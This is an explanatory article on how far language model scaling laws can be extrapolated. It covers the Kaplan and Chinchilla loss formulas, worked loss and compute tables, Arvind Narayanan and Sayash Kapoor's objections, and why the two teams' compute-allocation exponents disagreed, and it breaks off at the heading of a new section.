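# How far can language model scaling laws be extrapolated?

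## What is a scaling law, and what does extrapolating one mean?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and a scaling law is a formula that relates how well it predicts to the resources used to make it. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, measure each one's prediction error, and fit a curve to the results. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

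Developers routinely use these curves to plan training. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it first trains small ones and fits a curve to their results to estimate what the large one should achieve. People also use the curves for a much bolder purpose, to argue that AI will keep improving as computing power grows by many more factors of ten. How far the curves support that argument depends on what they measure and on how a fitted curve behaves beyond the range of its data.

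### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used had about 1.4 tokens per word. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model works through a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth, and 4.61 if it was one hundredth. When researchers quote a model's loss, they mean the average of these values over text the model has not trained on, so a lower loss means better predictions.

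Nats are hard to picture, and many papers use perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is effectively the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 1.94 nats is a perplexity of about 7.

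On the input side, N stands for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, which training sets) and D for the number of tokens the model trains on. Compute, C, is the count of arithmetic operations spent on training, in FLOP (floating-point operations). It follows from the other two. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, and so

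$$C \approx 6ND.$$

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared the approximation with an itemised count for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%.

### Power laws, and how to read a log-log plot

A power law is a relation of the form y = k·x^(−a). Multiplying x by a given factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of x. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues made for model size, the exponent a is 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k − a·log x, a straight line with slope −a. Papers on scaling therefore plot their results on log-log axes, where equal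 distances along an axis represent multiplication by equal factors.

A straight line on log-log axes looks like steady progress, which makes it easy to miss how slow the progress is. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) shows this with the best-known example, the compute chart of Kaplan and colleagues, where the loss falls from 6 nats to 3 as compute rises by a factor of about a million. The exponent for compute is only 0.050, and its reciprocal is 20, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute (2^20 is about 1.05 million). The slope on the page doesn't show this, because the charts stretch each axis so that the line runs from corner to corner.

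Another problem with a pure power law is that the predicted loss falls toward zero. Language is partly unpredictable (it has entropy), so no reader, human or machine, could predict every next word with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their data but wrote that the trends must eventually level off for this reason. Later work therefore adds a constant to the formula, the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches but never goes below. Scaling can reduce only the loss above that constant, called the reducible loss.

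When the formula includes a constant floor, the loss no longer makes a straight line on log-log axes. Only the loss minus the floor does, and the floor is not known in advance. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes in passing that fitting a power law is not, in general, the same as fitting a line on a log-log plot. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested power laws with and without a floor on Pythia, a public suite of models, using a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. The power law without a floor underpredicted the loss of the 12-billion-parameter model by 0.50 nats. Adding a floor, with the curve fitted on a grid of five pilot models, cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to about 6%. On a parallel set of Pythia models, trained on text with duplicates removed, the improvement was smaller, from 22% to 10%.

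### The Chinchilla formula

The version that most later discussion uses comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. It takes its nickname from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they trained to test their analysis.

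E is the irreducible loss, meant to correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of finite size, which cannot represent every pattern in language even after perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. Dynomight's *First principles on AI scaling* calls the last two terms "model error" and "data error". Because the terms add, a larger model cannot fully make up for a shortage of data, nor can more data fully make up for a model that is too small. If an infinitely large model were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, A/N^α would vanish but B/D^β would stay at 0.163, so the loss could not fall below 1.853 nats.

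The five constants are estimates that Hoffmann and colleagues chose to minimise the mismatch between the formula and the measured losses. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, later re-estimated them from partly reconstructed data. The constants are also specific to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues say the same about their own constants and write that several have no fundamental meaning. So 1.69 is not a universal constant, and losses on different datasets are not comparable.

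For any fixed amount of compute, some split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss, and researchers call that split compute-optimal. The usual rule of thumb, from the Chinchilla work, is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this rule is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect a model to be used heavily often train a smaller one on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

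Chinchilla follows the rule, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats. The table shows the loss calculated from the published constants when both numbers are multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000. Since compute is proportional to N times D, each row takes 100 times as much compute as the row above.

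| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss (nats) | Gain over row above | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 | 0.123 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.752 | 0.061 | 5.8 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10^29 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 1.722 | 0.031 | 5.6 |

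Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about half of the remaining reducible loss, so the gain halves from row to row. Splitting the budget to minimize the loss predicted by the formula hardly helps, because the reducible loss then falls as C^(−0.154), and halving it still takes about 90 times the compute.

Every row in this table comes from the same formula, yet a plot of the raw loss would flatten. A flattening loss curve is therefore not evidence by itself that the law has failed, because a law can hold perfectly while each additional dollar reduces the loss very little. People who argue about whether scaling is "hitting a wall" often confuse these diminishing returns with a failure of the law.

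The small improvements in the last rows may still matter. The loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or hopeless to predict, so a small change in the average could reflect a large change on the few tokens that require some understanding. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the distance from the floor is more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in it might represent a significant boost in quality. That distance falls from 0.247 in the top row to 0.032 in the bottom one, which is a big improvement. We can't tell from the formula which way of measuring the improvement is right.

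### Inside and outside the fitted range

The fitted range of a scaling law is the span of model sizes, data and compute covered by the training runs used to fit it. Estimating the loss of a new run is interpolation if the run falls inside that range, where measured points on both sides constrain the estimate, and extrapolation if it falls outside, where there are measured points on only one side.

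By this definition, even the first row of the table is an extrapolation. The models behind the formula went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and Chinchilla used roughly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed compute budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Their central claim, that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, depended on an extrapolation of about that size, which they then checked by training Chinchilla. They were more cautious about longer extrapolations, writing of "significant uncertainty extrapolating out many orders of magnitude". The bottom row of the table extrapolates another million times further.

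Small errors in a fitted scaling law grow as it is extrapolated further. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range. If, hypothetically, the true exponent for reducible loss against compute were 0.02 lower than the fitted one, reducible loss would be about 10% higher than forecast at two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the fitted range, and about 32% higher at six.

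The floor, E, is a bigger worry, at least with these constants. It makes up 1.69 of the 1.722 nats in the bottom row, but no run has come close to a loss that low, and the value of E comes only from a fit. An error of 0.05 in E would be larger than all the reducible loss remaining at that point, so a forecast that far out is mostly an estimate of E.

Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their own scaling laws contradict each other when extrapolated far enough. One related loss to compute and the other related loss to data, and both fitted well, with no sign of the conflict inside the fitted range. Under their recipe for efficient training, the amount of data grows slowly as compute rises, so the data curve allows the loss to fall only as C^(−0.03), where C is compute. The compute curve has it falling faster, as C^(−0.05). The two curves eventually cross, and beyond that point the compute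 curve predicts a lower loss than the data curve allows, so at least one of them must fail by then. Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing near 10^24 FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Extrapolation also assumes that everything the formula leaves out, such as the kind of text, the design of the model and the training procedure, stays the same. Statistical error bands don't cover this assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that different experimental regimes can have different slopes, and concludes that one should treat a scaling law as a local empirical model. A developer who switches to better text or a better architecture moves to a different curve, which may well be lower, but the old fit gives no information about it.

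### Three trends that share a name

So far, "scaling" has meant that loss falls as compute rises. People also commonly use the word for abilities improving with compute, and for compute growing from year to year. Beren, a blogger with experience training models, writes that clear scaling laws exist only for the relation between parameters, the amount of data from a fixed source, and loss on that same kind of data. Beren thinks scaling works much more broadly than that, but that people apply the idea of a proven law more widely than is technically warranted.

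The Chinchilla formula has no term for abilities such as doing algebra or answering a legal question. Lower loss and higher ability have often gone together, as they did with Chinchilla and its predecessor Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens and used about the same compute. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.993 nats, 0.057 more than Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%, though the two also differed in some smaller details of training. The difference in loss between the second and third rows of the table is about the same size, but the formula doesn't predict whether that step would add another seven points, thirty, or none. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that average loss follows a smooth curve, while performance on single tasks may improve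 steadily with scale, plateau, or, in a few cases, get worse.

The growth of compute over time is a different kind of trend, since it describes what companies buy and build. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. At that rate, one row of the table takes just under three years, and the whole table less than nine. But growth could slow for lack of money or electricity even if the loss formula still held, or continue for a decade while the loss curve bent away from the formula. Predicting from a straight loss curve that models will be far more capable in 2035 therefore requires extrapolating all three relations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

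Charts of ability against calendar date are the easiest to misread because they combine all three trends. Forethought attributes much of the disagreement about scaling to progress having been impressive per year but poor per unit of resources, with rapidly growing budgets making up the difference. These charts can also change slope for reasons outside the three trends. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute over the whole period since 2020. The index sped up because developers had found another way to improve a pretrained model, so its steeper slope is not evidence for or against the loss curve continuing.

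## What does Arvind Narayanan object to?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, accepts that loss falls predictably with scale but objects to what people infer from it. In *AI scaling myths*, a June 2024 post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), he and Sayash Kapoor dispute the view that the trends so far will hold for many more orders of magnitude and could take language models all the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One definition of AGI they mention is AI that can perform any economically valuable job as effectively as any human. They see "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

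### The argument of 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models improve with striking regularity as developers increase model size, data and compute, and that this pattern holds across many orders of magnitude. But scaling laws measure this improvement as a fall in perplexity, which they consider "more or less irrelevant to end users". Users care whether a model can do things that smaller models couldn't, which researchers call emergent abilities. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, no law governs when those abilities appear. New abilities have come with scale so far, but they see no empirical regularity that would justify confidence that this will continue indefinitely.

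They soften this in a footnote, where they acknowledge that emergence would become predictable if researchers found a measure of each ability that improves smoothly with scale, but that such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. Later evidence partly supports the premise, since it shows some regularity in task performance but far from a law. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of the cases they examined, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

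Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that new abilities could stop appearing while the loss keeps falling, because language models may learn only the tasks that their training text represents. Once the text covers every task it ever will, adding more would bring no new abilities. Making training more efficient wouldn't help either, because the limit would come from what the text contains and not from how quickly a model learns it. They lean toward this view but call the evidence incomplete. The poor results they cite on tests of unfamiliar tasks all predate the first reasoning models. The idea is also hard for independent researchers to check. As a reader pointed out in the comments on AI Snake Oil, they can't search the training sets of the latest models, so when a model shows a new ability they can't tell whether the text already contained the task.

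They also argue that no exponential trend lasts forever, and that when growth stops suddenly, "the trendline itself contains no clue that it is about to plateau". Their examples are CPU clock speeds and aircraft speeds. Both record what manufacturers built year by year, so they are much more like the growth of training budgets than like a curve of loss against compute.

Narayanan and Kapoor think how far those budgets grow is ultimately a business decision, and in mid-2024 they thought the market was pushing developers toward smaller models. Many applications were already possible but cost too much to run, especially those that call a model tens or hundreds of times for a single task. Leading developers no longer disclosed model sizes, so Narayanan and Kapoor used prices as a rough guide to size. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was about as capable or better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet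 cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected good training text to become scarce and expensive.

Developers can make models smaller while still increasing training compute, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expected it to keep growing for a while. They note that Meta used 20 times as much compute to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the original Llama of about the same size. The Chinchilla formula shows why a developer might do this. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, it predicts a loss of 1.949 nats. For Chinchilla, which has almost nine times the parameters and used slightly less training compute, it predicts 1.937. Llama 3's real loss will differ because its dataset does, but the comparison shows how far extra text can make up for a smaller model. A commenter on the post also objected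 that the companies' capital spending hardly suggested a lasting retreat from large models. Compute could still stop growing, as the business premise suggests, but the premise is a weak reason to expect it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that perhaps a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling remain, and perhaps none. This hedge fits their premises better than their claim that there is "virtually no chance" that scaling alone will lead to AGI. If no regularity governs new abilities and a plateau can't be predicted from trendlines, nobody can be confident about whether the next few factors of ten will bring AGI. To be nearly certain that they won't, Narayanan and Kapoor need the idea that models can't go far beyond their training text, which they admit is unsettled. Their claim is also only about scaling alone. Progress since then doesn't test what bigger pretraining runs would have achieved by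 themselves, because within months developers were releasing models with additional training in reasoning.

### From better models to useful ones

In October 2024 Narayanan gave the objection a different form in an interview with Nathan Lambert, *Interviewing Arvind Narayanan on making sense of AI hype*. Lambert, who works on language models at the research institute AI2, guessed that lower loss helps because a larger model is slightly more reliable at each token, and small gains compound over a long piece of work. He borrowed the arithmetic from chip manufacturing. If a process has a thousand steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, the whole process succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Lambert expected scaling to keep working in this mathematical sense, but didn't think that guaranteed anything of value.

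Narayanan agreed, and said that people who expect more were making a "fundamental category error". He expected scaling to keep making models better, but only in a limited sense that doesn't readily translate into doing useful things. His example was GPT-4, which caused excitement by passing the bar exam and the medical licensing exam. When lawyers and doctors tried to use such models, the hard problems turned out to be about fitting them into their work. He argued that much of what those jobs require exists in people's minds and relationships, not in any text, and that a model can learn it only by being used in an organisation and making mistakes there. That takes time, because a developer deploys a product with a hundred users, improves it until a thousand can use it, and so on. Narayanan was at least 90% confident that many fields would follow this path, as self-driving cars had. Lambert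 doubted the comparison because software can spread faster than cars. Narayanan replied that they probably disagreed about how much of medicine or law is purely digital.

In June, Narayanan objected that loss is a poor guide to abilities, which were what mattered. By October he had a different objection, treating even a striking ability like passing the bar exam as a poor guide to usefulness. So even someone who could predict abilities perfectly from loss would still have to show that those abilities were useful in practice, and scaling laws contain no information about that. Ramez Naam reports a gap of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends project. He finds the gap growing, although he also calls the capabilities impressive.

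In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published in December 2024, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. Journalists had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and some prominent insiders had started saying that the age of scaling was over. Narayanan and his coauthors thought "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's generation, because developers had already used most of the readily available data. Going further would take new ideas, such as training on video itself instead of transcripts, and nobody had shown that developers had tried many such ideas and failed. Companies had reportedly trained larger models without releasing them, but the reason could have been technical trouble during training just as well as disappointing results. "Maybe model scaling is over; maybe not," they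 concluded. They were also unimpressed by insiders' confidence in either direction, and estimated that private information gives companies an advantage of a few months at most.

One remark in that essay seems to conflict with the June post. The three write that newer models had "predictably brought capability improvements each year across a vast swath of domains". So there was an empirical regularity after all, though a loose one. The two statements are compatible if the regularity is only that models get more capable, and doesn't cover which abilities appear or how long the improvement lasts. Still, a loose regularity that has held for several years is some evidence about the next tenfold increase in scale, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it little weight in June.

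Since then Narayanan has argued mostly about what happens after AI gains new capabilities. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), he and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world, rather than to a superintelligent species. Their thesis could hold even if scaling continues to improve models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers drawn to the thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it.

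His most testable remarks come from *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who worries that AI's largest effects could arrive suddenly. He says he has seen nothing to suggest that more compute, without new innovations, can make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) reliable. He also says that if skills learned in games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks, that would count against his claim that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. He would find it "super convincing" if a small team built a reliable shopping agent, even one too slow and expensive to sell. Cotra's main reply is that the slow spread of AI through the economy may not matter if companies use it almost entirely to build better AI. That could produce the first explosive consequences long before the most cautious hospitals and law firms adopt AI.

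Narayanan has since accepted that agents can do more on their own. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for withholding the code and logs, but also wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. The Google example doesn't settle how reliable agents are, because Google described one successful run and did not say how many attempts came before it.

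He has not changed his mind about the consequences. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says that he and Kapoor are "not AI skeptics" but expect the transformation to take decades, no matter how quickly measured capabilities improve. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference, defends the "normal technology" framework as correct unless some discontinuity occurs. In September, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own AI research its models were doing. Narayanan responded that delegating tasks to AI is not the same as automating them, and that neither amounts to faster progress. He noted that many software teams already have AI write nearly all of their code but ship only moderately faster.

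Narayanan and Kapoor do not withdraw the 2024 argument in any of this. They still list *AI scaling myths* in *At a glance*, their index of their most important essays, with the subtitle "Scaling will run out. The question is when."

### Too few data?

Narayanan doesn't argue in any of these pieces that there are too few data to support a projection over many more factors of ten. A reader could take the 2024 post that way, because he and Kapoor call trend extrapolation "baseless speculation" there. The closest he comes to it is in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), which is about the risk of catastrophe, not scaling. The sample-size objection is therefore a reconstruction. It could mean that there are too few independent trends, that the fitted range is too narrow, that there are too few runs at the largest scale,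 or that too few past trends of this kind lasted. Only the last is close to anything he wrote. The other three cast doubt on the loss curve, which he grants, so even a complete answer to them wouldn't answer his own objection.

Take independent trends. Hundreds of training runs can amount to very little evidence if one team made them all with the same text, the same kind of model and the same training procedure, because whatever is peculiar to that setup affects every run. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth only

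$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had more than 400 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, a value picked purely for illustration, 400 runs would be worth about two. Nor do separate charts for parameters, data and compute count as three confirmations, since compute follows from the other two. More runs of the same sort wouldn't help much. Fits by other teams, using different text and different model designs, would, particularly if they agreed on the exponents as well as on the general shape.

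The complaint about a narrow range applies to the loss. The inputs span many orders of magnitude, but Forethought points out that the loss covers only about half an order of magnitude in each of the famous charts, and many different curves look straight over so short a stretch. Waiting for a wider range of losses isn't practical, because on Kaplan and colleagues' compute curve a tenfold fall in loss would take 10^20 times as much compute. The precision of the measurements matters more than their range. If repeated runs differed by a hundredth of a nat, a fall from 6 nats to 3 would be 300 times the noise, and far fewer rival curves would fit the data than the narrow range suggests. To answer the complaint, researchers would have to fit both straight and bending curves and show that the bending ones do worse at predicting runs not used in the fit.

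Even a very straight line may reflect the training recipe as much as the effect of model size. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Metz trained eight image models of different widths and got a surprisingly straight line over more than two orders of magnitude. He then tried to extend it by a little over one more. He had trained every model for 30,000 updates, and the eight results can't show whether that number would still suit a model ten times wider than any of them.

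Runs at the largest scale are so expensive that only a handful of points support the far end of any curve, where a bend would first show. The public record would also make the trend look better than it is if companies have been training larger models and not releasing the disappointing ones, as Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor thought possible. The best remedy is for a developer to write down a forecast before a large run and publish it afterward whatever the outcome. One precise forecast of this kind, far beyond the fitted range, would be better evidence than dozens of extra small runs.

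The remaining evidence is the history of other trends. Clock speeds and aircraft speeds both stopped rising, but Narayanan and Kapoor chose them for that reason, so these examples show that sudden plateaus happen but not how often. Scott Alexander starts from the opposite default in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He argues that if we know nothing else about a trend, our median guess should be that it will continue for about as long as it already has. To choose between these defaults, we would need a list of technological trends chosen without regard to how they ended, with a record of how much further each one went.

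Narayanan and Kapoor also write that researchers have always been terrible at predicting how much further the current approach could go. In the comments on AI Snake Oil, one reader replied that the errors have gone both ways, since experts failed to foresee the jump in language models' abilities, and another said that most errors of the past ten years underestimated progress. Neither gave a count. Narayanan and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a case of overoptimism, and say they would like to see a systematic analysis of insiders' predictions over the past decade. If the commenters are right, forecasters' poor record is a reason to allow for more progress than expected as well as less, and it can't support expecting a plateau.

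## How wide is the measured range, and do independent studies agree?

Well over a thousand published training runs support the scaling laws for language models, but most of the teams trained the same kind of model on similar text. The teams agree that loss falls smoothly with scale but have disagreed about the exponents. The best-known dispute came largely from how one team counted parameters and trained its smallest models.

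### The measured range

Researchers found power laws in machine learning long before large language models. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), reports that Banko and Brill found one in 2001 for the task of picking the right word from a set of easily confused ones. In 2017 Hestness and colleagues reported similar laws for translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues later studied only language, and mostly one design, the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use.

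Hoffmann and colleagues then trained larger transformers on more text and reached a different conclusion about how to allocate compute. Two later studies tried to explain the difference. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) relies mostly on mathematical analysis, checked by training a few tiny models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) analyses more than 900 runs, over twice as many as Hoffmann and colleagues had, though with much smaller models.

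| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 768 to 1.5 billion, without embeddings | 22 million to 23 billion | about eight orders of magnitude | WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 million to 16 billion | 5 billion to 500 billion | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21, in nine fixed budgets | MassiveText (web pages, books, news, code) |
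| Pearce and Song | 0.8 million to 4.6 million | 262 million to 524 million | 1.3 × 10^15 to 1.4 × 10^16 | BookCorpus |
| Porian and colleagues | 5 million to 901 million | up to about 10 billion at the best split | 1.3 × 10^16 to 2.6 × 10^19, plus one run at 8 × 10^19 | RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2 (web pages) |

Kaplan and colleagues tested by far the widest range of model sizes, but their smallest models are very odd. Their parameter counts exclude embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. A one-layer model with 768 parameters by their count would have about 410,000 more in its embeddings. They left one-layer models out when fitting their main compute curve, because the losses showed a lump where the models went from one layer to two. Their range of dataset sizes is much narrower, which they describe as "over two orders of magnitude", and their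 formula fitted poorly on the smallest datasets.

The top of the range matters more for extrapolation, and few teams have worked there. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 13 involved models with more than 2 billion parameters, and most stayed below 1 billion. The nine compute budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues used span a factor of 500, which is less than three orders of magnitude. The popular image of one line across seven or eight orders of magnitude comes from a single team that used small models, and the studies of larger models cover much shorter ranges.

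### Bigger models or more text?

The two studies disagree about how best to divide training compute, C, between model size and number of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as about C^0.5.

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and now gets 1,000 times as much compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponents, the developer should make the model 155 times larger and use only 6.5 times as much text, which gives 155 billion parameters and about 130 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, both should grow about 32-fold, to 32 billion parameters and 630 billion tokens. The two recommendations differ by a factor of five in both model size and amount of text.

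The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.07 nats for the 155-billion-parameter model and 2.00 for the smaller one. By the same formula, the developer could have reached 2.07 with an even split and about 27% of the compute. This calculation assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues are right, but they also compared the two rules directly by training a model of roughly the size each recommends for a budget of 10^21 FLOP. The model that followed their rule, with 2.8 billion parameters, finished with a lower loss than the one with 4.7 billion.

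Developers had meanwhile followed the earlier rule. Its exponent, fitted to small models, was wrong, so for years they trained large models with too many parameters for the amount of data. Porian and colleagues write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The largest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter.

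### Why the two teams disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters, had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (the warmup) and lower it afterwards (the decay). Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, designed for about 130 billion tokens. When they read off the loss early in a run, the learning rate had barely begun to fall, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a short run with a schedule designed for its length.

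Pearce and Song found a simpler cause in the embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues had a reason for leaving these out, which was that models of different depths then fell on a single clean trend. In a large model the choice hardly matters. In a small one it matters enormously. Pearce and Song fitted a curve to the sizes of the Chinchilla models and found that the total number of parameters is roughly

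$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

where N here leaves out the embeddings. With this formula, embeddings make up 83% of a model whose N is 1 million, half of one whose N is 10 million, and 3.5% of one whose N is 1.5 billion. As models grow through this range, N grows faster than the true size does, because it starts as a small fraction of the total and ends up as nearly all of it. The best model size then seems to rise faster with compute than it really does.

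To see how large this effect is, Pearce and Song assumed the Chinchilla loss formula was correct and rewrote it in Kaplan and colleagues' units. In those units, the best model size no longer follows a power law. With constants from a later refit, the exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models and 0.51 for very large ones, and it varies in between. When they simulated 20 models across Kaplan and colleagues' range and fitted a single power law, they got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the original constants. They also tested the effect more directly by training real models of five sizes and analysing the same runs twice. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

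Porian and colleagues approached the problem by experiment. Kaplan and colleagues' figure of 0.73 already included a correction for batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update), and the exponent taken straight from their runs was 0.88. Porian and colleagues first imitated the original setup and got 0.84 on RefinedWeb. Then they corrected it in stages:

1. They counted the compute used by the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for every token. Leaving this out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The exponent fell to 0.71.
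2. They shortened the warmup. Kaplan and colleagues had used about 1.6 billion tokens of warmup for every model, so that small models reached their best stopping point before the warmup was over. With the warmup matched to model size, the exponent fell to 0.60.
3. They matched the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. This lowered the exponent only to 0.57.
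4. They went back to a constant learning rate after warmup, and chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. With the original batch size, a small model would get only a few hundred updates at its best token count. The exponent fell to 0.50.

On OpenWebText2 the exponent fell similarly, from 0.86 to 0.52. In the reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' setup on RefinedWeb, the best ratio of tokens to parameters ranged from 8 to 1,536 depending on the compute budget. After all the corrections, the best ratio stayed between 14 and 16.

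Pearce and Song identify the parameter count as the main cause, while in Porian and colleagues' sequence it accounts for a little over a third of the fall in the exponent. The results differ partly because Pearce and Song were explaining the corrected exponent of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues started from the raw 0.88. Both groups agree that the learning-rate decay, previously the only published explanation, was a minor factor.

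The wrong exponent came from a very close fit, which should worry anyone who extrapolates. In the imitation of the original setup, the straight line had an R² of 0.999, meaning that it accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85. The corrected fit had a slightly lower R² of 0.997. These statistics measure how far the points scatter around the line, and the small models' points weren't scattered. Their errors were all in the same direction and shrank steadily as the models got larger, which looks just like a steeper line on a log-log plot.

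Kaplan and colleagues gave bad advice about how to divide compute, but they still had a fairly good picture of how loss falls with it. Porian and colleagues found that the long warmup and large batches made small models worse, while leaving the last layer out of the count understated the compute they used. The two errors nearly cancelled, "perhaps coincidentally", so the first and last of Porian and colleagues' loss curves are almost identical. This is somewhat reassuring for people who project loss, although a forecast that relies on two errors cancelling may fail if either error changes.

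### How much depends on the fitting

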